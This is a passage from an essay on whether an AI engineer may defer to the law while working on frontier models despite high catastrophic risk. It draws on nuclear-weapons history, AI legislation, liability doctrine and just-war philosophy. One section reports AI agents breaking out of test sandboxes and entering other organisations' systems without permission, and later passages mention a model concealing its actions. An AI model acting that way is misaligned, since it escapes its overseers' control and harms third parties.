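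The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file and accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that much of the file was invented, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues couldn't hear his real reasons at the one time when those reasons might have persuaded someone else to leave.

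The purpose of the work was decisive for Rotblat. The bomb was as dangerous in 1942 as in 1944, and the US government backed the project throughout, though as Saunders points out, Congress knew very little about it. But by 1944 the reason for building the bomb had gone. When Rotblat later asked others with the same reason why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others were afraid for their careers. He considered even these people a minority with a social conscience. The majority, he wrote, were "not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work. So he saw deference to the authorities as a way of avoiding the moral question.

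A worker who joins an AI company because somebody less careful might develop the technology first will find it harder than Rotblat did to know when that reason no longer applies. Rotblat was worried about one enemy's project, which had either stopped or not, and even then he found out late. Saunders quotes Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, as saying that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. For the AI worker, there may always be another careless company, or a country that might produce one. Unless she decides in advance what would count as the end of the danger from competitors, she could keep relying on the same reason for the rest of her career.

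After leaving the Manhattan Project, Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. But he wrote that because he wasn't an absolute pacifist, he couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Matthiesen and the Pantex workers

The last stage in the production of every American nuclear weapon took place at the Pantex plant outside Amarillo, Texas. Leroy Matthiesen was the priest of a nearby parish for most of the 1970s. In U.S. Catholic's *Let's drop the bomb*, he recalls that when parishioners came to him with qualms about working there, he tried to reassure them. He became bishop of Amarillo in 1980. He later credited a Catholic employee and his wife, who had come to him with troubled consciences, with finally moving him to speak out.

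In August 1981, after President Reagan decided to produce neutron bombs, Matthiesen wrote a statement that The Texas Observer (1981) printed in full. Most of it criticised the arms race, but one sentence urged people who made or stockpiled nuclear bombs "to consider what they are doing, to resign from such activities", and to look for peaceful work.

Matthiesen treated the taking of life as decisive. He told The Texas Observer that if Amarillo had an abortion clinic, he would feel bound to tell a Catholic not to work there, and he asked how weapons work was different. He granted "some validity" to the argument that the neutron bomb would deter an attack. But the Catholic doctrine of just war allows people to defend themselves against unjust aggression, and he thought no defence was possible against such weapons.

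He didn't dispute that the work was legal. Governments of both parties had approved it, and he expected a poll would show that most Americans wanted "bigger and better bombs". He also wasn't asking anyone to break the law. Six religious protesters who had climbed the plant's outer fence had invited him to join them, and he had refused because he thought such actions provoked violence.

About 2,400 people worked at Pantex. At least one of them, Eloy Ramos, a father of four, quit after the bishop's appeal, according to the obituary in the National Catholic Reporter. He said he felt honoured to be the first to leave over nuclear weapons. Others may have left without telling a reporter, but the appeal didn't slow the plant. *How Much Is Enough?* (Holley, 1982) found 2,500 people working there a year later and assembling at least three weapons a day. Pantex was the largest industrial employer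 in the region, and national unemployment was close to 10 per cent.

Ramos achieved almost nothing by Saunders's standard or Carlsmith's, since the plant carried on without him. But he resigned on principle rather than to reduce the number of bombs. He said that people have no right to destroy everything God has given them, and on that view it doesn't matter whether somebody else takes the job. Carlsmith allows for a principle like this when he admits that good results may not make taking part permissible. Anyone who holds such a principle will think the engineer should leave even if her company is the most careful in the world.

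### Bethe's appeal to scientists

Hans Bethe changed his mind about weapons work more than once. He joined Los Alamos during the war because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and he ran its theoretical division. He thought the hydrogen bomb unnecessary and of little military value. But once Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to build one, he believed the United States had to have it before the Soviet Union did. The encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes his explanation: "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." This is the same argument as Elmore's Anthropic Defense, though Bethe wasn't comfortable with it. He said it had seemed quite logical, but that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

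In 1995, at the age of 88, Bethe wrote a short open letter, *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, calling on "all scientists in all countries" to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He added that governments might or might not agree to stop, but that individual scientists could still influence the outcome "by withholding their skills". This reverses his earlier argument. Somebody else will do the work only if they are willing, and Bethe was trying to reduce the number of willing scientists by addressing all of them at once.

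The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) reports that the federation endorsed his letter and released it in Hiroshima that July. The federation had never made such a call to colleagues in its fifty years. Observers remarked that scientists find it much easier to ask governments to act than to ask their colleagues to, because an appeal to colleagues implies criticism of those who continue the work. The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made the easier kind of appeal, to a government.

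Bethe judged weapons work mainly by whether the weapon was needed. He thought it was needed while Hitler might get one, and again, reluctantly, during the arms race with the Soviet Union. By 1995 the major powers were dismantling weapons, and he no longer saw a need. Weapons work for the US government was legal throughout, so legality can't explain why his answer changed.

Bethe and Rotblat never agreed about how the United States used the bomb. On the day the Federation released the appeal, Rotblat gave a lecture in Hiroshima and apologised to the Japanese people as a scientist. He said of the bombs, "Their use was unjustified. Their making was necessary." Bethe believed that dropping them had saved Japanese as well as American lives by ending the war quickly. Both men had worked on the bomb and had thought about its use for fifty years, and at least one of them was wrong. The engineer could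 also be wrong about whether her company makes the world safer, however carefully she has thought about it.

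## Does the law permit frontier AI work, or has it not yet decided?

The engineer's work is legal, either because lawmakers weighed the risk and chose to allow it or because they never decided whether to. Someone who leaves the decision to the law is in a much better position if lawmakers weighed the risk.

American nuclear power is an example of the first case. Nobody may run a reactor without a federal licence, and in 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the level of risk it was prepared to accept. For people living nearby, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of a quick death from all other accidents. An engineer at the plant who worries about a meltdown can look up that figure and decide whether she agrees with it. The engineer with the 10 per cent estimate has no such figure, although several governments now regulate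 her employer.

### What the frontier AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The company that offers such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine companies and order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

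California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

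Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, that also regulates developers without banning the training of frontier models. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would treat a developer as complying if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements, and would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

None of these laws forbids a company to train a frontier model, but a company could still break the law by training one. California can fine a large developer up to a million dollars for violating its own safety framework, for example if the developer commits in the framework to stop at a certain level of danger and then carries on. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice similarly agree to decide what level of systemic risk is acceptable and not to continue developing a model that exceeds it.

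In both places the company chooses how much risk is acceptable. An engineer in California who says she leaves that decision to the law is therefore largely leaving it to her employer.

The federal government requires less than the states do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in September that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Food trucks do need a permit before they open, but Casar was exaggerating, given the state laws.

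### Bills that lawmakers dropped

A defender of the engineer could say that these governments have decided to permit the work. They knew about the danger, wrote laws about it and let the training continue, much as a city that licenses taxis has decided to allow them.

The history of the laws gives this some support. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the final law, negotiated with the governor, omitted it. Politicians in both states considered a rule against unreasonable risk and enacted a law mainly about disclosure instead.

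But Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not say the risk was acceptable. And both legislatures had voted for the ban. If the engineer wants the considered judgement of elected representatives, those votes count against her at least as much as the veto counts for her. The disclosure laws don't settle the matter either, since people often ask for information because they haven't decided.

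Congress has spent more effort on who should regulate AI than on how much risk to allow. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the House of Representatives passed a bill in May 2025 with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any rule aimed at AI, but Congress later removed the moratorium. A Senate proposal for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI had not reached a floor debate when LegisLetter's *S. 2938* recorded its progress. House members have also been working on a broader bill, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the bill would define. The engineer would need a definition like that, but so far it exists only in a draft.

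American judges are wary of reading much into Congress's failure to act. The Supreme Court has warned that a bill's failure can have several explanations. Members may have opposed it, run out of time, or thought existing law already covered the problem. The same caution applies to the engineer. She can truthfully say that lawmakers have considered disclosure and decided to require it, but they have not decided whether a 10 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable.

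### Agents that entered other companies' systems

Training a model is legal, but some of what models did in 2026 may not have been. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes cases at three companies. During testing, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment, compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and gained access to four other services. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems without permission. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up gave it internet access.

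The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the hacking as "violating the law" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. This is a politician's description rather than a court's, and it is doubtful under criminal law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge a model, so they would have to show that a person or a company intended the break-in.

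The obvious precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988 that jammed thousands of computers. He had not meant to do any damage, but the judges upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. According to MeriTalk, the AI companies were trying to keep their models contained, so they seem not to have intended any unauthorized access.

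The organisations that were hacked could sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the hacks. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which gets easier with each incident. Under an old rule about animals, the owner of a normally tame dog is strictly liable for a bite only if he knew the dog was dangerous, which he usually does once it has bitten somebody. Judges don't have to apply this rule to AI agents, but a company that knows its agents have escaped before will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen another escape.

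None of this makes it illegal to train the models. If a carmaker's test driver runs someone over, the police investigate the driver and perhaps the company's safety procedures, but the company can still make cars. These incidents create a legal problem for the engineer only if she helped to cause one, for example by connecting a test machine to the internet against instructions.

### Liability for lawful activities

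The law has long dealt with activities that are legal but likely to hurt someone. In the 1860s an English mill owner, John Rylands, had a reservoir built on his land. The water burst through old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had done nothing illegal and had not been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay. The judges held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land for his own purposes keeps it there at his own risk.

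American courts apply a version of this rule, called strict liability, to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the modern test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that judges should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems this way.

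Whether courts would impose strict liability depends largely on whether care is enough to prevent the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to impose it on a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, because the leak was the kind of accident that careful handling prevents. An AI company that claims it can make its models safe could therefore resist strict liability more easily than one that admits nobody knows how. The engineer believes there is a serious danger even if her colleagues are careful, so on her own estimate the case for strict liability is strong. But the liability would fall on the company, because it carries on the activity, and nobody could be compensated after an extinction.

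A person who obeys every relevant statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. In March 1928, a storm off the New Jersey coast sank two barges. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their masters had missed the weather warnings. No statute required tugs to carry radio receivers, and few owners supplied them, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An AI company that justifies skipping a safety test on the grounds that its competitors skip it too is making the same argument as the tug owners.

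The Supreme Court held in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) that a regulator can reject a safety rule without preventing others from imposing it. Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 after she fell from a motorboat and the propeller struck her. Her husband sued the engine's maker, which argued that it was protected because the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. All nine justices rejected this defense because the Coast Guard had not decided that nobody else could require guards.

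Alexis Geier, however, lost her case against Honda after she was injured in a car without an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices because they wanted a mixture on the roads. In 2000 the Court held, by five votes to four, that this policy barred her from suing Honda over its choice.

The frontier AI laws are more like the Coast Guard's decision. They neither ban dangerous training nor aim to protect a company's freedom to do it. So even in court, where people might expect legality to matter most, the lack of a ban does not show that a company took enough care. An employee is in principle also liable for her own negligence, but victims nearly always sue the employer, which is liable for its employees' negligence and has more money.

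In 2001 the International Law Commission, which had restated the Nuremberg principles half a century earlier, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities "not prohibited by international law". Under the articles, no such activity should go ahead until the state where it takes place has assessed the risk and authorised it. That state should also notify any states likely to be affected and consult them if they ask.

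The articles define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A 10 per cent chance of human extinction would easily meet that definition. It is less clear that the articles cover AI, because the harm has to come through an activity's "physical consequences", and the drafters had in mind activities like running dams and chemical plants. Even if the articles do cover AI, they are not a treaty.

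The 2001 articles apply only to states. In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should pay after an accident, and recommended that countries make the operator liable without proof of fault. In its commentary, the Commission explains that "operator" does not include employees running the activity at the time. Under these rules, the engineer's country may owe other countries a proper assessment and her company may owe victims compensation, but she has no obligations herself.

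### Reckless endangerment

The engineer has more to fear from criminal law, because it can apply to her personally. Many American states punish reckless endangerment even when no one is hurt. In New York, the lesser offence is recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury to someone else. The more serious offence requires a grave risk of death and "depraved indifference to human life". California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, has no general offence of this kind.

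If a prosecutor in New York did charge her, he could begin with her own estimate that everybody faces a ten per cent chance of death. That is not much lower than the 17 per cent chance in Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, which a jury would readily call a substantial risk.

But the 10 per cent is her estimate for systems of this kind, built by several companies over many years. The prosecutor would have to prove that her own conduct created a substantial risk, and the risk she added by restarting one training run might be tiny. He would also have to prove that taking that risk was a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave. Her lawyer would call other engineers who do the same work, and experts who put the danger close to zero. The jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the work was unjustifiable, although legislatures that have studied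 it have not reached that conclusion.

New York's highest court has also required more than knowledge of a general danger, at least where people have died. In 1976 an explosion at a Warner-Lambert chewing-gum factory in Queens killed six workers. The company and several of its managers knew that dust from the process could explode, and the company's insurer had warned them. In 1980 the court dismissed the homicide charges because the prosecutors had not shown that the defendants could have foreseen what set off the explosion. The engineer could make a similar argument, since she expects that things may go badly wrong but can't say how.

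The prosecution of the Ford Motor Company shows how hard such cases are even after a disaster. In 1978 three teenagers in Indiana died when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. Prosecutors accused the company of reckless homicide over the placement of the fuel tank. The law that allowed the charge was so new that the judge limited the case to whether Ford had recklessly failed to repair the car, or to warn its owner, in the few weeks before the crash. The jury acquitted Ford, and no engineer stood trial.

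A charge is easier to imagine against someone who does a specific dangerous thing. Suppose an AI agent has shut down a hospital's computers, and a manager puts the agent back online the next day to meet a deadline. He would be taking a known risk with identifiable patients, and a prosecutor would not need a theory about the future of AI. Convicting the engineer under these statutes for ordinary work would require a jury, and then an appeal court, to apply them very broadly.

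### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In 2026 two members of Congress tried to make part of the work a crime. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it with Casar on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

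The definition of superintelligence changed between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the day of the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, according to the press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity. The change matters because the first definition would have included a model that only matched people at many tasks, and some engineers might say they had already built one.

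The bill would affect the engineer's job long before anyone built a superintelligence. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold the European Union also uses. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The bill would also ban what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

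Accounts differ about who could go to prison. The sponsors' summary says that "persons" could get up to 20 years, and Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, published before the bill appeared, took this to mean developers in general. Teknofilo's later *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* says that people who recklessly violate the rules could be imprisoned only if they are decision-makers at authorised companies or outsiders. Other staff would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, also later, agrees about who could be imprisoned. The later accounts are more likely to be right, since they describe the bill as introduced and include distinctions that a one-page summary would leave out.

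On that reading, the engineer would lose her career for restarting a banned training run, and the executive who ordered it could go to prison. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility. It also settles whether a rank-and-file employee's contribution is enough for guilt, which McKinnon's crime of postericide leaves open. And because the bill applies only to future conduct, nobody could complain that they weren't warned.

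The bill is still a proposal and, according to Tom's Guide, remains in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds in a Congress under Republican control. The November elections don't change its legal status. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even some people who want tighter control of AI have held back from supporting it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach".

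The engineer could say with more confidence that her representatives had accepted the risk if Congress debated the bill and voted it down than if the bill died in committee without a vote.

### Lobbying for silence

AI companies have helped to create the gap in the law that their employees might rely on. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The industry isn't united, however. Anthropic supported SB 53, and by September 2026 the Los Angeles Times was listing Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk among the technology leaders who wanted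 more government oversight.

It seems unfair for a company to fight a rule and then cite the lack of that rule as permission, since lawmakers who are persuaded not to regulate something don't necessarily approve of it.

The reply is that lobbying is a legal way to influence the law. Campaigners for a ban lobby too, and in a democracy the losing side can't dismiss a result just because the winners argued for it. American law protects lobbying strongly. In 1961 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust case against railroads that had campaigned for laws to hurt the trucking industry. The railroads had disguised some of their publicity as the work of independent groups. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that the antitrust laws did not apply to a campaign to influence legislation.

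That reply is right about a company that argues openly and tells lawmakers what it knows. If lawmakers hear both sides and leave the work legal, the company can rely on their decision as much as anyone else can. But the railroad case also shows that lobbying can be both lawful and dishonest. A defendant who wins an acquittal by hiding evidence goes free, but he can't use the verdict to prove his innocence. Similarly, a company that plays down its own test results may keep its legal freedom to train models, but it can't cite that freedom as evidence that lawmakers found the risk acceptable.

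The engineer probably had nothing to do with her company's lobbying, and it would be wrong to blame her for it. But she can't read more permission into the law's silence than the company can. If she knows that her employer kept something important from lawmakers, she has less reason than the general public to trust the result.

Employees also take part in politics themselves, sometimes against their employers' commercial interests. The Los Angeles Times reported that several had endorsed the Sanders bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and did not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", said that he was speaking only for himself and that a ban would be an improvement. Both men were using the political process, as the argument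 from authority recommends. But neither could say that the absence of a ban had reassured him, because both had just urged Congress to pass one.

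## May a worker defer to the law when she knows more than lawmakers?

People often follow a rule because whoever wrote it knew more than they do, as in Raz's example of safety regulations written by experts. The engineer, however, knows more about her work than the legislators who leave it legal. She sees how a new model behaves before anyone outside the company has heard of it, while they may never have seen a training run. The closest case to hers in the Nuremberg tradition is the ordinary soldier in a war of aggression. The war is a crime, but a soldier who follows the rules of combat commits none, even if he knows his country is the aggressor.

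### Generals acquitted of aggressive war

The American judges in the High Command case tried fourteen senior German officers. According to Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 12*, one of them killed himself during the trial. The first charge was that they had planned or waged aggressive war. Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb had written a memorandum in October 1939 against attacking France through neutral Belgium, but he later commanded army groups in the invasions of France and the Soviet Union. The judges acquitted him and all the others on the first charge.

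The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reprints the judges' reasoning. They reasoned that a war uses violence to carry out a policy, and is criminal if the people who chose the policy had a criminal purpose. They therefore confined guilt for aggression to people "at the policy level". They didn't accept that Hitler alone was guilty, since no dictator can prepare and fight a war by himself. They placed the boundary of guilt somewhere between him and the common soldier, but declined to fix it for every case.

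Whatever his rank, an officer was guilty only if he knew the war was aggressive, could shape or influence the policy, and either furthered it or failed to use his influence against it.

The judges stopped there because they thought international law develops from what nations agree on. They accepted the Kellogg–Briand Pact as evidence that aggressive war was a crime, but found no general agreement that people who merely carry out a policy of aggression are criminals. They also saw the ordinary soldier as an instrument of the policy makers because he was under rigid military discipline.

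The judges said that refusing to carry out Hitler's wars would have been "the honourable and righteous thing to do", and that the generals' failure to refuse was "morally reprimandable" but not criminal. So the engineer can't use the judgment to show that people who commit no crime do nothing wrong.

Article 8 bis, added to the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2010, keeps the limit. Only a person "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action can commit the crime (quoted in crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression*). This is narrower than the 1948 test, because an adviser may influence a policy without controlling or directing it. The statute applies the same limit to accomplices, so prosecutors can't charge the soldier with assisting the aggression either.

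If states ever made reckless AI development an international crime on this model, a chief executive could be guilty of it but the engineer could not, even if she knew everything he knew. A chief scientist whose advice usually determines when the next training run begins would be a harder case.

### Walzer and McMahan on the ordinary soldier

Philosophers disagree about whether the soldier does anything wrong. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides are moral equals, with an "equal right to kill". He held leaders responsible for the war and soldiers responsible only for how they fight.

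Walzer likens soldiers who choose to fight to men who agree to a contest. Soldiers who have no choice, he argues, share a kind of servitude, and the crime belongs to whoever forced them to fight. He also sees some nobility in serving when one's country calls, so he declines to condemn Erwin Rommel, a general who served Hitler but apparently kept the rules of war.

If Walzer's view applied to AI, the engineer would be responsible for following the company's safety rules, but not for the company's decision to build the model. The same would be true of an engineer at the most reckless company in the industry. Carlsmith could hardly accept that, since his case for Anthropic depends on its being better than its competitors. Walzer's reasons also don't fit the engineer well, because the people her work endangers haven't agreed to any contest with her, and nobody forces her to do the work.

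In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Jeff McMahan, a philosopher then at Rutgers University, rejects Walzer's view even for war. He points out that you don't lose your right not to be attacked by defending yourself against a malicious attacker. Soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion don't lose it either, so an invader who shoots them kills innocent people for an unjust end. International law doesn't treat the invader's fighting as a crime, but that doesn't make it morally permissible.

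The law may have practical reasons not to punish such a soldier. In later work McMahan argues that soldiers who expected punishment merely for having fought would be less willing to surrender. Soldiers spared for that reason may still have acted wrongly.

McMahan thinks that pressure can only partly excuse a soldier. If someone threatens to kill you unless you fight another person to the death, the threat doesn't give you a right to kill him, just as needing a transplant wouldn't give you a right to his organs. The threat reduces your blame roughly in proportion to what you stand to lose. A conscript who would be shot for refusing has a strong excuse, whereas an engineer who would lose her salary and some unvested shares has a weak one. Ignorance also excuses to varying degrees. A private who has heard only his government's propaganda is less to blame than a general who has read the plans,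 but the engineer can't claim ignorance of a danger she has estimated herself.

McMahan's soldiers differ from the engineer because McMahan concentrates on wars with unjust goals, and a company that hopes to cure diseases has a good goal. But he also notes that a war for a just cause is still unjust if it does too much damage. If the engineer's work is wrong, it is probably wrong for that reason.

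### Estlund's jailer

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, defends a kind of deference that doesn't require the soldier to change his mind. *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* describes a jailer named Jason who is guarding a man sentenced to 20 years for embezzling $1,000. Jason knows that any sentence over five years is indefensible, and he could easily let the man escape after five. Estlund thinks Jason should hold the man for all 20, because the sentence came from a fair court and Jason is not the judge.

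In a harder version, an executioner in Texas can see that the condemned man is innocent, although an honest jury convicted him. Estlund argues that if capital punishment is ever just, the executioner is permitted to carry out the sentence and may even have a duty to. McMahan thinks that some acts are too terrible for any institution to make permissible, and that knowingly executing an innocent person is one of them. Estlund replies that McMahan must either say that the jailer should ignore the court too or explain why only a death sentence is different.

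For Estlund, an order has authority only if it results from a fair and competent attempt to get the answer right, which he calls the honest mistake standard. Suppose citizens voted on who should go to prison according to whom they would like to see there. Their votes might count equally, but nobody would be trying to find out who was guilty, so the jailer could no longer say that somebody else was handling that question. Estlund also limits how large the mistake can be. An order that is far from what justice would allow, such as an order to torture a prisoner, has no authority however carefully people arrived at it.

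If a democracy honestly but mistakenly concludes that another country is a serious threat, its soldiers should therefore fight, even those who disagree. Their part in the unjust war is "sanitized precisely because" they were following orders. This supports something like the Nuremberg defence, but not for the Nuremberg defendants, because Nazi Germany made no honest attempt to find out whether its wars were just.

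Other philosophers doubt that the argument works even for soldiers. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (Venezia and Sánchez Brígido, 2023) argues that the argument doesn't adequately separate the seriously wrong orders that bind a soldier from those that don't. *Fighting Unjust Wars* (Renzo, 2025) agrees with Estlund that soldiers must sometimes obey, but doubts the comparison with the jailer. The prisoner is subject to the court that convicted him, so he may have a duty to accept even its mistakes, but the people an army attacks have no such duty to the state that sent it.

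Most of the people whom frontier AI might kill are in the same position as the people under attack, because Congress doesn't represent them. Even if a vote in Congress could commit Americans to accepting the risk, it couldn't commit a family in Lagos who would also be exposed to it.

### The conditions applied to an AI company

The soldier in Estlund's argument gets his order from the state, whereas the engineer gets hers from a manager whose authority rests on an employment contract. Estlund observes that a mugger can't justify himself by saying he has a boss, because a criminal boss has no political authority. An AI company also has no political authority over the strangers it endangers, even though it is not a criminal gang.

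The company may be making an honest attempt to understand the risk. Some of its staff are employed to look for dangerous behaviour and record what they find. But the people who decide whether to continue also have investors to satisfy and competitors to beat. This gives them a financial interest in continuing, and a juror with a similar interest in the verdict would be disqualified.

A legislature is more plausibly an honest process, but it can go wrong too. Estlund's warning signs include restricted public debate, official deception and an imbalance of power in favour of those more eager for war. An industry that spends heavily to defeat its critics creates a similar imbalance. Estlund accepts that all politics has some of these faults and that they don't automatically remove a decision's authority, so the engineer would have to judge how bad they were.

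In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) explicitly requires that the authority have access to all the significant evidence and arguments available to the soldier, and that it have weighed them. Ordinary soldiers usually know less than their government, which the online magazine Lacuna gives as one reason they should defer to it. The engineer may know more than her government, so this is the condition that fits her worst.

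On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection. All seven astronauts died. The officials may have decided honestly, but an engineer who had taken part in the argument could not have treated their approval as an answer to the objection.

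The engineer should not overestimate how much she knows that lawmakers don't. Hubinger has given his estimate in public, so any legislator can learn that some insiders put the risk above 10 per cent. Legislators usually lack the details, such as how a model behaved in a particular test or how close the company came to stopping. A diligent legislator can know as much as the engineer does if her own estimate rests on published arguments, but not if it rests on something she saw in last week's test results.

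### How an engineer differs from a soldier

Deference to the law is easier to defend for the engineer than for a soldier. A soldier who obeys the order to fight may shoot a man who has done nothing wrong, while an engineer who restarts a training run adds a little to a risk, and whether anyone dies will depend on many other people. A public decision would therefore only have to permit her contribution to a risk, not a killing. However, that risk could endanger everyone alive, which a soldier's orders rarely do.

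The engineer is also much freer to leave than a soldier or a jailer. Governments conscript many soldiers, and Lacuna points out that even volunteers can find it hard to get out. Estlund thinks a jailer may resign with due notice, but he hesitates to say that the jailer may quit at once to avoid carrying out a sentence. If every replacement were allowed to do the same, nobody would be obliged to carry out the court's decision. The engineer's work doesn't carry out a decision of that kind, so if all her colleagues resigned on the same morning, they would ruin the company's plans without defying the public.

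Armies also have a special need for obedience. McMahan argues on his opponents' behalf that a moment's hesitation can get people killed, and that commanders often can't share the secret information behind an order. Little of this applies to a training run, since a company can usually delay one for an afternoon while someone answers a question.

Still, the debate isn't only about soldiers. Renzo thinks the same issues arise if a government, in good faith, orders its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people in another country. He would say the citizens have some duty to obey, although a stronger duty may override it. But the engineer can't easily use his argument, because her government hasn't ordered her to do anything.

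### Telling lawmakers what she knows

If lawmakers don't know what she knows, the obvious remedy is to tell them. Estlund allows that the jailer may first have to contest the sentence, and thinks he should carry it out if the court duly considers his protest and stands by its decision.

The engineer could do something similar. Suppose she tells a legislative committee about a test in which a model concealed what it was doing. The committee checks her account and holds a hearing, and the legislature votes to let such training continue under a licence. She still thinks this is a mistake, but the lawmakers have weighed her evidence. If their decision is within the range of reasonable error, she can rely on it much as the jailer relies on the court. She would still have to answer Renzo's point about people in other countries.

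If the committee never replies, she has done something useful but has not gained the right to defer to the law, because lawmakers can't weigh evidence in a letter that nobody has read. Writing once isn't enough either, because the next model may behave in ways the committee never considered.

Writing may also put her at risk. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover someone who fixes training runs. A colleague on a safety team could report the same facts with more protection.

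Estlund gives her a further reason to speak. He thinks soldiers often have information that a people who care about justice would need to make a decision worthy of a soldier's obedience. The same may be true of AI employees.

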